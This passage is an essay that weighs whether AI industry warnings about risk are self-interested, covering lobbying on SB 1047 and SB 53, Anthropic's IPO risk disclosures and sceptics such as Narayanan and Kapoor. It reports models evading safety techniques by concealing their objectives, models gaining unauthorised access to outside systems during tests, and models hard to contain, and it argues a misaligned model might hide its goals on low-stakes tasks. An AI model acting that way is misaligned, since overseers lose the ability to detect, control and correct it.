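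OpenAI's conduct is more consistent than Sam Altman's statements. The company opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped finance the campaign against state safety laws. A company trying to frighten legislators into regulating its rivals would not do that. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency is the best evidence for the regulatory capture theory, but he had dropped the idea by 2025.

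### What Anthropic gains from rules it already meets

The charge is harder to dismiss for Anthropic, which supports some laws. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the kind of safety protocol that SB 53 requires, so it could comply at little extra cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. A bank worried about rogue agents may well prefer the supplier with the most cautious reputation.

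Fixed costs also favour the biggest companies. Suppose that complying with a law costs $20m a year (an invented figure). Anthropic took in $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, compliance would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its annual revenue, compared with 4% for a developer that had just passed SB 53's revenue threshold of $500m.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The first claim is incomplete. Anthropic opposed the July 2024 version, but after Scott Wiener accepted many of its amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing is still right about the general direction. The company asked for weaker enforcement and preferred a law that mostly required what it was already doing.

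In his October 2025 answer to Sacks, Amodei said that he tries to spare small developers and that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That reasoning applies to start-ups that build on Claude, but not to those that train competing models. But SB 53 doesn't restrict open weights, although cheap open models probably threaten Anthropic's prices more than any small company does.

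The slowdown Anthropic has proposed would cost it much more than SB 53. It first suggested one in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, on the condition that competitors around the world agree and that somebody enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz reads its later filing as taking the same position, that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. A joint slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead. But Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has promised to spend about $750bn on computing, and that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Those commitments give it a strong reason to want fast growth.

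### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In November 2026 Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79bn (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, which US law requires before such a sale, shows whether the company told investors the same thing it told the public.

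Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, by Ortutay's count. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to them. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. It also disclosed that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

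Anthropic warned both the public and its shareholders that AI was dangerous, but in different tones. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely and is worried about extinction himself, found that it mentioned the subject only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also complains that it has little about the risks to people other than investors. If Anthropic used doom to raise money, one would expect to find the most of it in the prospectus, but the company tried to sound normal there.

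Lawyers had their own reasons to include the warning. The State of AI, a small news site, had pointed out before the sale that one of Anthropic's senior alignment researchers had already spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, so a filing that played down that risk would have contradicted him.

A company also risks little by warning shareholders about extinction. Extinction would make shares in Anthropic and Coca-Cola equally worthless, so the possibility gives investors no reason to choose one over the other. By contrast, an uninsured lawsuit after a Claude model broke into a hospital would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not those of other companies. The disclosures about break-ins and insurance are therefore better evidence of candour than the warning about extinction. Neither put investors off, and the shares sold for more than the expected range.

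### People who pay for what they say

Warnings are most informative when they go against the speaker's financial interests. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts ruled. It also warned them that its views on safety might provoke "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The dispute was about how governments use AI rather than about extinction, but it shows that the company will sometimes give up sales for a principle.

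Musk supported SB 1047 although he owned xAI, which was large enough that it could expect the bill to cover it. He had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he owned xAI. But his record is mixed, because he incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause. In 2024 he was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so he may not have minded that the bill would inconvenience a rival.

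Geoffrey Hinton is a clearer example of someone speaking against his own financial interest. He left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he changed his mind while Google was still paying him. If his financial interest had shaped his view, we would expect his view to change after he left, not before. He was 75 and could afford to retire, which made leaving a smaller sacrifice but didn't give him a motive to warn people.

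In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Holding back a finished product costs money at once, but it can also save money, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions would embarrass the company and invite lawsuits. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

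Axios reported on 24 November, less than a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Of all the recent warnings, these are the hardest to explain as salesmanship. Calling a model too powerful to sell could be seen as advertising, but a company cannot charge customers for a model it never releases, and staff who own shares would lose money if training stopped.

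### Khosla against Andreessen

Sometimes two investors disagree and each holds the view that suits his portfolio. Vinod Khosla's firm put $50m into OpenAI in 2019. In March 2024, after Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, Khosla defended the company on X and asked whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen, whose firm had backed Mistral and who sat on Meta's board, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source.

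Andreessen then argued that if AI really was like the bomb, OpenAI would need the security of a weapons laboratory. Because it plainly lacked that security, he said, Khosla should assume that China was already stealing its models and should want the government to take the company over.

Both men's holdings give roughly equal reason to discount their views, so knowing what each owned does not help to decide between them. Andreessen was right that secrecy protects little without security. But he had not shown that publishing a model is harmless, because a free download puts it in far more hands than a theft by one government does. Khosla's comparison with the bomb was poor because a language model has thousands of uses rather than one, so keeping models closed gives up benefits that keeping bomb designs secret did not.

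Both men may have been sincere. Khosla may have invested in OpenAI because he thought powerful AI needed a careful owner, and Andreessen had believed in open software for decades. Andreessen's position also did not fully match his interests, because his firm held shares in OpenAI.

### The dismissive view without the money

Sceptics with nothing obvious to gain deserve the most serious consideration. Many of the researchers Bristow and colleagues describe think it very unlikely or impossible that AI will escape human control in the foreseeable future. They compete with safety researchers for attention and funding, which gives them some interest in the debate, but they have no stake in the success of AI companies.

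Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful case in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They have a book and a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, so they have some reputation to protect. They do not call the dangers negligible, but they think AI will matter as much as electricity did and spread about as gradually, giving people time to deal with its faults.

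They start by separating the invention of a method from the development of products based on it and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A hospital will not entrust its patients to a model just because it passed an exam, and the more dangerous the task, the longer the checks take.

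Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only what people give it the means to do. Organisations can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other complex machinery, without needing a supervisor cleverer than the system. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get an important job, such as running a power station, because a system that pursued its instructions with no regard for context would fail at errands long before then.

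They therefore want governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks, rather than restrict who can have powerful models. Restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone at once.

The main reply is that AI adoption may be fastest where it is most dangerous. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A laboratory doesn't need approval from a hospital committee or bank regulator to use its own new model, and criminals don't wait for approval either. The idea that misaligned systems will reveal themselves on low-stakes tasks also assumes that they behave the same regardless of the stakes. A model that can conceal its objectives might do those tasks perfectly.

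Narayanan and Kapoor could answer some of this. Better enclosures would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, as LeCun argued, and Anthropic found no evidence that its four models had pursued any goal beyond the task they were given. On that evidence, the trouble so far looks like bad security engineering, which has normal remedies.

Whether it stays one depends on how quickly the systems improve compared with the enclosures. Their argument is convincing about hospitals and factories, where people control the pace, but much less so about the laboratories, where AI now helps set it. They also ask governments to monitor how AI fails and to pay for research on its risks, because they accept they might be wrong. Their position is therefore closer to SB 53 than to that of the investors who campaigned to override it.
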